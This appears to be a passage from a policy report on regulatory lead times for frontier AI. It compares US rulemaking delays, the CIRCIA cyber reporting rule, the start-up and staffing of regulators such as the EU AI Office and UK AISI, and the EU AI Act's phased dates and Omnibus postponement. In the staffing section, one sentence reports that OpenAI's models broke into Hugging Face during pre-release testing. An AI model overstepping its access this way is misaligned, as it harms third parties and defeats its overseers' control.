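In the early 1990s American legal scholars began to argue that rulemaking had "ossified". They said courts, Congress and the White House had imposed so many requirements that agencies could no longer write necessary rules in a reasonable time and often avoided writing them. If the scholars were right, Congress could not expect quick rules under an AI law unless it changed the procedure.

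The Yackees tested the claim that rulemaking had stalled between 1976 and 1990 by comparing Interior Department rules from those years with earlier ones. The department's output grew by more than half in the later period, and the share of proposals that became final rules hardly changed, going from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. But rules took longer to finish. The department completed about 80% of them within 200 days of the proposal before 1976, and only about 40% afterward.

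Yackee and Yackee accept that the slowdown is real but doubt that it is a serious problem. Only 17 of the 2,718 rules took five years or more. They also suggest that agencies used some of the extra time well. The average proposal from the National Park Service grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the agency began to answer comments properly. A final rule from 1959 had stated only that officials had considered "all relevant matters presented".

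Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long defended the ossification thesis and acknowledges that he isn't neutral, replied that the Yackees measured only the time after a rule is proposed. This leaves out the earlier period, when agencies try to protect the rule against lawsuits. In the study by Wagner and her co-authors, that period was more than twice as long as the one after the proposal. Pierce also objected to the Yackees' sample, because he thinks ossification affects only high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year. He conceded that agencies can still write uncontroversial rules quickly.

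Pierce also rejects the comparison between periods. Courts had begun to burden rulemaking before 1975, and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978, so the Yackees' earlier period already had some ossification. Pierce prefers to compare modern agencies with those that worked before courts reviewed them. Under an 1852 law, a federal board wrote safety rules for steamboats without court supervision, and within five years its measures had cut explosions by 80%. The modern car safety agency took almost 20 years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These two cases are hand-picked, and Pierce does not show that they are typical.

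Pierce is right about timing, but he takes the point too far. He applies the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. But the EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollutants, a hard and heavily litigated subject, and Pierce himself says that routine rules move fast. He also lacks systematic data on high-stakes rules. He admits that most studies of them look at only one or a few rules, and calls this a major gap.

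Public Citizen's figures, published four years later, fill part of that gap. Their average of 2.4 years supports Pierce's view that important rules are slower than the Yackees' studies suggest. His textbook, which the Yackees quote, makes the stronger claim that a decade is "not uncommon" for a single rule. The figures support that claim only for a few agencies, such as the one for workplace safety.

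In a 2010 study, the Yackees found that rules which went through White House review finished sooner than others, after allowing for agency budgets, deadlines and other factors. This complicates the usual explanation for the delays. They suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will read. But among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months, review was associated with more delay. A contested AI rule could easily end up in that minority.

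Elections can delay rules too. O'Connell reports that she and Jacob Gersen found that rules take longer if control of the White House or Congress changes after the proposal. She also found that presidents have usually started fewer rules in their first year than in later ones, and that agencies withdraw many unfinished proposals after a change of power. An agency can usually drop a proposal without asking anyone, whereas repealing a finished rule normally takes another round of notice and comment. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2028, the agency would still be drafting when the next president took office in January 2029.

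### A cyber reporting law still waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which is much like the laws Congress is considering for AI, illustrates this process. It will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress wrote those deadlines into the statute but left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law covers, and no company has to report anything under it until the final rule takes effect.

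President Biden signed the law on 15 March 2022. By 11 November 2026, nearly 56 months later, the rule was still not final.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 24 months, to March 2024 | CISA published it in April 2024, about three weeks late | The two years that Congress allowed |
| Final rule | 18 months after the proposal, to October 2025 | CISA missed this date and later targets, and sent the draft to OIRA on 1 October 2026 | The 18 months that Congress allowed, then a year of overrun, probably due to revisions and a new administration |
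| White House review | None of its own | Still under way on 11 November 2026, after 41 days | OIRA |

Most of the delay comes from the two deadlines Congress set. They add up to 42 months, or three-quarters of the time that had passed by 11 November. Even if CISA had kept to that schedule, companies would have had no duty to report until three and a half years after the president signed the law.

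The year of overrun before the draft reached OIRA is harder to explain from the dates alone. CISA had to answer the comments and decide how widely the rule would apply. The presidency changed hands in January 2025, nine months after the proposal, so new officials took over an unfinished rule. Gersen and O'Connell's finding is a reason to expect a delay in that situation, but it doesn't establish how much of the year was due to the election.

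By mid-November, OIRA had caused little of the delay. Its 90-day review period runs until 30 December 2026. The rule could take effect at the end of February 2027, almost five years after the statute was signed, if OIRA uses all 90 days, CISA publishes the rule immediately afterwards, and the 60-day wait for major rules applies. CISA could also set a later effective date.

If a successor to the FRONTIER Act passed in 2028 and its rules took as long as CIRCIA's, its duties would begin to bind in 2033, after Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system. Unlike CISA, a new AI agency would also have to hire its staff before writing rules.

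### Whether deadlines speed rules up

Congress often tries to hurry an agency by setting a deadline in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act would with several 180-day limits. Some statistical evidence suggests this helps. In the Yackees' 2010 study, rules with a deadline from Congress or a court were finished sooner than other rules, and Gersen and O'Connell also found that deadlines seem to shorten the process. Agency officials told GAO in 2009 that rules with a deadline may move faster, while other rules may have to wait.

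Agencies miss most statutory deadlines for rules, according to Pierce. He cites a 1985 study that found the EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines for rules in the Clean Air Act. The figure is old and covers one demanding law, so the share today could be quite different.

These findings can both be true. Suppose an agency would take four years to write a rule without a deadline, and Congress gives it two. If it finishes in three, it has missed the deadline by a year but still finished a year sooner than it otherwise would have. CISA published its proposal only three weeks after the date in the statute, which suggests that it took the first deadline seriously, although nobody can tell how long it would have taken without one.

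The statistics may also overstate how much deadlines help. Congress is more likely to set a deadline for a rule it cares about, and an agency would probably give such a rule priority anyway. If officials meet the deadline by taking staff off other rules, those rules will take longer. That delay might be acceptable for the sake of an urgent AI rule, but not if Congress sets a dozen equally short deadlines for the same small office.

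A deadline can also help an agency justify skipping part of the procedure. Between January 2021 and January 2025, agencies claimed a "good cause" exception from the 60-day wait for 70 major rules. For 17 of them, the agencies cited a deadline in the law, according to GAO.

### Issuing rules before the public comments

The same exception lets an agency skip the proposal if it finds that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publishes its reasons with the rule. Agencies often then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they invite comments.

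An agency can also use a direct final rule for uncontroversial changes. The rule takes effect on a set date unless someone sends in an adverse comment, and then the agency has to withdraw it. This route would be of little use for binding safety duties, because one objection from an AI company could stop the rule.

Agencies use the exception fairly often. GAO found that they issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, about 11% of all major rules in that period. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, and the agencies cited good cause for 82. For most of the others, they relied on other exceptions, such as the one for grants and loans, or on statutes that waived the usual procedure.

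Agencies normally issued no more than ten such rules a year, but during the pandemic they issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. They issued 55 expedited rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them. Congress had ordered one agency, the Small Business Administration, to write rules for a new loan programme without the usual notice. The agency issued 30 rules under that order, and for 14 of them it relied on the order instead of claiming good cause.

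Agencies can also use interim rules to carry out a new statute when there is too little time before its duties begin. Congress passed the No Surprises Act, which protects patients from unexpected medical bills, in December 2020, and its duties were to apply from January 2022. Four agencies issued a joint interim rule in July 2021, less than seven months after the law passed. They acknowledged that the full procedure might have produced a rule by January, but said that insurers and hospitals would have had too little time to prepare. CISA could not make that argument for CIRCIA, because Congress had tied the start of that law's duties to the final rule.

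Agencies do less analysis when they issue rules this quickly. Only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules reported their expected economic effects, compared with 38 of the 41 interim rules from before the emergency. Interim rules also aren't always temporary. Agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116, but had not issued final rules for 64 of those by the time of GAO's review. An interim rule on AI could therefore stay in force for years with whatever mistakes the agency made in a hurry.

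GAO counted how often agencies claimed good cause but did not judge whether the claims were justified. Courts decide that, and they read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule that let diesel engine makers keep selling engines that broke the emission limits if they paid a penalty. The EPA wanted to rescue one manufacturer, and the judges did not consider that an emergency. The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), when it let an interim rule on vaccination for health workers take effect. The government argued that the rule would save lives if issued before winter, and the Court did not hold the two months spent drafting it against the government.

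An agency that wanted to regulate frontier AI this way would still need a statute giving it the power, because good cause excuses it only from the procedure. It would also need evidence of an urgent danger. An incident, or tests showing a dangerous ability in a model already on sale, would make a much stronger case than a forecast that transformative AI might arrive within two years. If the agency had long known of the danger and done nothing, a court could reasonably ask why it had no time for comments now. If the agency lost, it might have to start again with a proposal. A waiver from Congress, like the one for the pandemic loans, avoids most of this risk.

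Officials can also use the good-cause exception to weaken regulation. In 2017 the health department relied partly on it to postpone a requirement that restaurants display nutrition information. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to repeal certain rules without notice and comment wherever the exception allowed it. GAO does not yet know how much this will change agencies' use of the exception, but an administration that opposed an AI rule could try to repeal it as quickly as its predecessor issued it.

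## Building the body that enforces the law

Recently created regulators took between seven months and a year to open after the law passed, and one took almost two years to publish its first draft rule. An existing agency can begin work within weeks, but it needs about as long as a new one to finish the rules, and it may have to hire many people for an unfamiliar subject such as frontier AI.

### What a regulator needs before it can act

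A regulator needs money, a head, staff with the right skills, written procedures and the legal power to obtain information. The government can arrange the money and the head at the same time. The agency may have to wait for the next annual budget if the statute does not supply the money, and the head may have to wait for a vote in the legislature. The agency usually needs both before it can hire senior staff, because few people accept a senior post before they know who will run the agency. The staff then write the procedures, which set out how to open a case, how a company can see the evidence and reply to it, and who decides on the fine. If officials impose a fine without such procedures, a court may well overturn it.

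A statute can give a regulator the power to demand information from its first day, but that power is of little use until the agency employs people who know what to ask for and can judge the answers. An AI regulator needs people who can test a model or find the weak points in a company's own safety tests. AI companies want to hire the same people, so recruitment may well take longer than any other part of setting up the agency.

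The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had to restart some of this work when its job grew. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that also gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. In the proposal's financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts. It also said the Office had yet to develop some of its enforcement procedures, and most of its IT tools for the AI Act were still in development or close to launch. The Commission planned a start-up period from 2026 to 2027, although the Office had existed since 2024.

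### Four start-ups compared

The table counts from the day the law passed, so the gaps in it are not lead times.

| Body | Law passed | Body open | First rule or duty in effect | First penalty | Longest gap and its main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | July 2011, with rules inherited from older agencies | July 2012 | Two gaps of 12 months: setting up the Bureau, then building its first case |
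| California Privacy Protection Agency | November 2020 | June 2021 | January 2023 | March 2025 | 26 months from duty to penalty: a later enforcement date, a lawsuit and a long investigation |
| Ofcom, under the UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | Already open | March 2025 | October 2025 | 17 months from law to duty: writing the codes of practice |
| EU AI Office | June 2024 | January 2024 | August 2025, for general-purpose AI models | None reported by early December 2026 | 16 months so far from duty to penalty: no enforcement powers for the first 12 |

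Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers and bank customers. The Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it did not have to wait for an annual budget. Treasury officials ran it during the first year, and when it opened it took over staff, powers and existing rules from older agencies. But Republican senators blocked the nominee for director, Richard Cordray, until President Obama appointed him without Senate consent in January 2012. Before then the Bureau could supervise large banks but could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other firms outside banking. The dispute over Cordray probably did little to delay the Bureau's first penalty, $25 million against Capital One, because Capital One is a bank.

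Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency by ballot measure in November 2020. The measure included $5 million for the first year, so a lack of money did not cause the delays that followed. State leaders named the five board members in March 2021, the board first met in June, and it appointed an executive director in October. The law called for final rules by July 2022, but the agency did not publish its first proposed rules until that month, 20 months after the vote.

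The rules took effect in March 2023, shortly after the law's new duties did. The agency could not enforce those duties until July, and a judge postponed enforcement of the new rules until March 2024. An appeals court reversed that decision a few weeks before the postponement was due to end. The first penalty under the privacy law, $632,500 against Honda, came from a review of carmakers that the agency had announced in July 2023. The agency had fined a few data brokers under a different law before it penalized Honda.

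The EU opened its AI Office before it had finished the AI Act. The Commission set up the Office on 24 January 2024, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Act entered into force in August. The Act itself imposed the longest delay. Companies had to comply with the duties on new general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Office had no power to enforce them for another year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). More staff in 2025 would not have brought that date forward. The Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of getting the power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

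### Whether an existing agency saves time

The UK made Ofcom, which had regulated broadcasting and telecoms since 2003, the enforcer of its online safety law. The government chose Ofcom in 2020, almost three years before the Online Safety Act passed, and Ofcom hired a few hundred people for the job while Parliament was still debating the bill. It published its first draft codes of practice two weeks after the Act became law, whereas the Californian agency had taken 20 months to reach the same stage.

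The UK did much of the work of building the enforcer (counted as E in the lead-time formula) while it was still passing the law (P). A government that does this risks paying for staff and then losing the vote. A US agency would find it harder to start early, because it can generally spend money only on purposes that Congress has approved.

Ofcom's head start did not help much with the later stages. It spent 13 months consulting on and finishing the codes, and companies then had three months to assess their risks before the duties began. Its first fine came two years after the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the same time. It had to build an organisation from nothing but inherited its rules, whereas Ofcom had to write its own. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information, which is much easier to prove than an unsafe service.

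Some existing US enforcers were little or no faster than new ones. CISA already existed when Congress gave it the cyber reporting law, but it took 25 months to propose a rule. California's new agency took five months less, although it also had to find a board, a director and staff. California's attorney general, who enforced the state's earlier privacy law, announced the first penalty 50 months after the law was signed in June 2018. The new agency took 52 months to announce its first penalty.

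These comparisons are rough, because the laws differ in size and difficulty and the timing of a first penalty depends partly on who breaks the law. But they suggest that using an existing agency mainly saves time at the start, between the vote and the first draft of the rules. If the rules then take two years or more, the time saved may not affect the enforcement date much.

An existing agency can also lack spare people. When the Commission planned the AI Office's extra tasks, it found that the Office could fill only 15 of the 53 posts with existing staff and would have to recruit the other 38, because the rest of its staff were busy carrying out the original Act. E comes close to zero only if the agency's present inspectors have the time and skill to do the new job. An agency that inspects banks or broadcasters probably has few people who can test a frontier model.

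### Two bodies that started fast

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is the best-known example of rapid hiring. Congress created it in November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and gave it a year to put federal staff in charge of passenger screening at every commercial airport. It met the deadline with more than 50,000 screeners. Congress had freed it from most civil service hiring rules and given it plenty of money, and a private contractor did much of the recruiting. Screeners needed only about 100 hours of training.

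In the rush, the cost of the recruitment contract rose from about $100 million to more than $700 million, and the TSA later dismissed over 1,000 screeners after completing their background checks. An AI regulator could also be exempted from hiring rules and use a contractor, but 100 hours of training would not prepare someone to evaluate frontier models. The regulator would need far fewer people, though, perhaps a few hundred.

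The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to what an AI regulator would need. According to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a government taskforce began the work in April 2023 and became the institute that November. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them in technical jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the EU AI Office, which has a law to enforce, had just over 125 staff that autumn.

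AISI started with about £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, outside much of the usual bureaucracy. According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, its technical jobs are open to people of almost any nationality, and it can sponsor their visas. Some jobs need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

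AISI also started fast because it isn't a regulator. Parliament did not have to pass a law first, and the institute did not need procedures for fining companies or defending the fines in court. But it depends on AI companies to let it test their models. In a Commons debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP called this voluntary arrangement "wholly insufficient" and asked for a legal power to delay or stop the launch of dangerous models. The minister replied that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch.

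If Parliament granted that power, AISI would need lawyers, formal procedures and a way for companies to appeal, but it would already have the specialists. Building the technical team before passing the law would therefore save time, even if the team had no powers at first. But companies that now share unreleased models with a research body might share less with an authority that could block those models, unless the law required them to share. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

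### Hiring people who understand frontier AI

In early 2024 the Commission expected the AI Office to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from other Commission departments, and counted on no extra money in the EU budget that runs to 2027, as Euronews (2024) reported from the minutes of a meeting with diplomats. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would pay for the Office and wanted reassurance that it would have enough staff. By that summer the plan had grown, as the title of the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* indicates.

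It took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025, the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In August 2026 it still had only about 145, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS. The Office may have hired more people than the difference suggests, because some staff left, including at least two who moved to AISI in 2025.

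Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models slightly lower, at 36. That unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people when the enforcement powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

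The Office also struggled to fill its top jobs. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but nobody held the post in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. The safety unit had no head in autumn 2025 either, but the Commission has since filled that post, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

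| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 145 (August 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | More than 40 in the AI safety unit (2026) | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | £65,000–145,000, or about $88,000–196,000 (September 2026) |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost all nationalities, for technical jobs |
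| Starting money | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Can compel companies | Yes, since August 2026 | No |

AISI pays more than the normal civil service rate by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute's advert *Misuse Red Team*, for researchers who try to break AI safeguards, offered £145,000 at the top level, almost half of it from the allowance. The AI Office must follow the EU's fixed pay scales, but the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the table suggests because EU staff pay little tax. Neither body can match the leading AI companies, where Transformer reports that technical staff can easily earn seven-figure packages.

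Pay is only part of the AI Office's difficulty in hiring. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts have an EU nationality, and that many of those who do prefer the United States or European AI hubs such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission is also under political pressure to balance staff nationalities. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, hiring takes several months and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. AISI also puts candidates through several rounds of tests and interviews, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the AI Office's difficulty.

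The Commission's latest recruitment drive has some of the same problems. In July 2026, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, the number of new posts in the Commission's financial statement. The recruitment notice, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), gives a slower timetable of about 40 openings during 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants must be EU citizens with two official EU languages, and the first contract lasts one year. If these are the same posts, the plan has slipped by at least six months, because the financial statement included half a year's pay for the extra staff in 2026.

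Estimates of how many people the Office needs are much higher than its current staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Nobody has run a regulator of this kind before, so these figures are informed guesses, but many people complain that the Office is understaffed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. The investigation also identified a problem that hiring cannot fix. The Act generally exempts tests carried out before a model's release, such as the one in which OpenAI's models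 broke into Hugging Face.

The US has the least money for this work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, against about £66 million for AISI, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the Center's whole budget would pay for 40. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. If Congress gave the Center a frontier AI law to enforce, it would be using an existing agency, but the Center would probably have to grow several times over.

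The AI Office will be short of staff for some time even if recruitment goes to plan. If its two enforcement units gained 40 people and lost none, they would have about 111 staff at the end of 2027, two-thirds of what Pour Demain recommends for 2030. A superhuman AI researcher could already exist by then, according to the November extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues.

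## The EU AI Act from proposal to penalties

The European Commission could first fine developers of general-purpose AI models 5.3 years after the first draft of the EU AI Act. The Act uses that term for models that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, will bind between 6.6 and 7.3 years after the first draft. Many of those rules were due to bind on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier.

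### Dates and lead times

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after almost 32 months. Lawyers then had to finish the wording and both institutions had to vote on it, so the Act did not enter into force until 1 August 2024, nearly eight months later. Passage took 39 months, compared with an average of 17 for laws that, like this one, pass at first reading.

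Each group of duties in the Act has its own application date. All dates in the table fall on the second of the month, and years are measured from the April 2021 proposal.

| Duty | Binds from | Years to that date | Enforceable from | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | 3.8 | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models new to the market since August 2025 | August 2025 | 4.3 | August 2026 | 5.3 |
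| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | 5.3 | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | 6.3 | August 2027 | 6.3 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | 6.6 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 (first planned for August 2027) | 7.3 | August 2028 | 7.3 |
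| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied | August 2030 | 9.3 | August 2030 | 9.3 |

The new dates for high-risk AI systems come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that the Commission proposed as the AI Omnibus.

The lead time for the bans is debatable. The Act's penalty rules applied from August 2025, 4.3 years after the proposal, so a country with an authority ready to act could in principle have fined a company then. But most of the powers to investigate came a year later, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates enforcement of the bans from August 2026.

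For general-purpose models, 5.3 years somewhat overstates how long the duties took, because the 2021 proposal had none and legislators added them during the negotiations.

Passing the Act took 39 of the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement for these models. The legislators wrote the other 24 into the Act as a waiting period, with one year before the duties applied and another before the Commission could penalise a breach. The AI Office was already open when the Act entered into force, and detailed guidance was available by July 2025. If the legislators had made the duties enforceable as soon as they applied, the lead time would have been 4.3 years, but the Office would have had fewer staff to enforce them.

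A new EU law that moved at the same pace from a first draft in December 2026 would become enforceable in March 2032.

### Why the duties start at different times

The legislators explained this order in the Act's preamble. They put the bans first because they considered the risks unacceptable and because a ban can matter in civil lawsuits before any authority enforces it. The provisions on national authorities and on notified bodies, the organisations that check whether certain products meet EU rules, came next because both had to be in place before the high-risk rules could work. The legislators also made the duties for general-purpose models apply early, citing the rapid pace of the technology.

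The high-risk rules came last because they require the most preparation. The developer of a hiring tool, for instance, must set up a risk management system, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The European Commission has also defended the gradual start as a way to learn from the first rules before the later ones begin.

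Phasing therefore meant that the duties that matter most for transformative AI applied early. The companies most likely to build it are developers of general-purpose models, and their duties began two to three years before the high-risk rules will bind anyone. Those duties also depended less on work by others. The main guidance for them, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, was due by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, but the start date did not change. The duties were in the Act itself, and the Code was only one way for a company to show compliance.

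During the year without penalties, the AI Office mostly talked to companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers from outside the EU, describes the office's approach that year as very cooperative. The delay gave companies time to prepare, but it also let them put off compliance with few consequences. A year after the duties began, the Commission found more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance. Some may have had only older models, which do not have to comply until August 2027, so it is unclear how many were breaking the law.

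### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The Act states many duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but a company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell from that word which tests to run or what error rate is acceptable. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that it meets the matching legal duty unless they can show otherwise.

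In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The work was hard to speed up because it required consensus among national delegations and because the drafters at first worked from a bill that legislators were still changing.

Companies can legally comply without a harmonised standard, but it is riskier and can be slower. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards. To self-assess a product that contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow harmonised standards for the AI part, or "common specifications", which the Commission can write as a substitute. Otherwise, it must pay a notified body to assess the product. Governments were late in setting up that system too, so many manufacturers might have had to wait for a small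 number of assessors.

Member states had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce most of the high-risk rules, and several were late. The European Parliament and Council cite these delays, along with the missing standards, as reasons for moving the dates. In August 2026, the European Commission was still warning that enforcement would depend on governments naming their authorities and giving them enough resources.

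Industry had also been asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Commission proposed a delay four and a half months after its spokesman had ruled one out.

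The practical reasons for the delay are hard to separate from the political ones. The standards were late, and companies would have struggled to comply without them. But the Act allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications as a substitute if the standards bodies missed their deadline, and the amending law lists those specifications among the things that were late. The Commission could have put more effort into them, so the missing standards alone do not explain why it chose a delay.

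### The AI Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that standards or other support were ready. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for high-risk uses and twelve months after it for regulated products. If no decision came, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

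The Parliament and the Council turned the two fallback dates into fixed ones, so the duties no longer depend on when the Commission judges the standards to be ready. This gave companies a date they could plan for, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready early.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators expected to finish in late April, but according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, they disagreed about how the Act should treat products already covered by EU safety laws. Their compromise included moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, so the Commission will write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, which the law firm Garrigues described as "at the very last minute", and it entered into force on 27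 July.

The law took 250 days to pass, about a fifth as long as the original Act. The approaching deadline helped, because a postponement agreed in September would have been too late for companies that had to comply from August. The law was also much narrower than the Act, and it gave most of the affected companies something they wanted. A law that imposed heavy new duties on AI developers would probably take longer than eight months.

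The Omnibus added one prohibition, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The issue became urgent during the negotiations. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, after such images made with its Grok tool appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Omnibus was proposed. Unlike the high-risk duties, it needed no technical standards, and few politicians wanted to oppose it.

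### Arguments for and against the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have cost companies a lot without making the rules effective. They said companies would have had to guess how to comply, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. The legislators also worried that authorities in different countries would interpret the same duties differently. CoinGeek reports that Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister whose government led the Council's work at the time, said the deal would reduce administrative costs and give companies legal certainty.

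Opponents objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. The rules begin in December 2027, so they will not help someone whom a faulty hiring or credit-scoring system rejects earlier that year. In November 2025 over 120 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to abandon its wider plans to loosen digital laws, which included the AI Omnibus. A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, and may lead others to expect the next deadline to move too.

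The 16-month postponement could exempt some systems for longer than 16 months, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date, it can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 could therefore stay exempt for as long as its design remains essentially the same. The effect depends on how often companies redesign their products, and many AI products change quickly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

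*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024, before the Omnibus proposal. The experts agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. The researchers count the Omnibus as deregulation and take it as a sign that the Act's durability is already weakening. But a supporter of the Omnibus could use the same finding to argue that duties without standards or authorities would have been poorly enforced. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, who might have given more weight to the costs.

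On balance, the case for some delay to the high-risk rules was strong by November 2025, because companies had less than nine months left and still lacked the standards. The case for exempting systems sold in the meantime was much weaker, because the legislators could have moved the start date and still required those systems to comply by a later deadline, as the Act does for older general-purpose models.

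The delay left the Commission's powers over frontier developers intact, because the Omnibus did not move the dates for general-purpose models. But the Omnibus lets the Commission finish some of its remaining work on high-risk AI shortly before the duties begin. For example, guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. If that guidance or the standards are delayed again, pressure for another postponement is likely.

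### Older and newer general-purpose models

A developer that had a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. The Omnibus changed other parts of the same article but did not change this rule. Legislators included the rule because developers could not easily document training they had done before they knew what the law would require.

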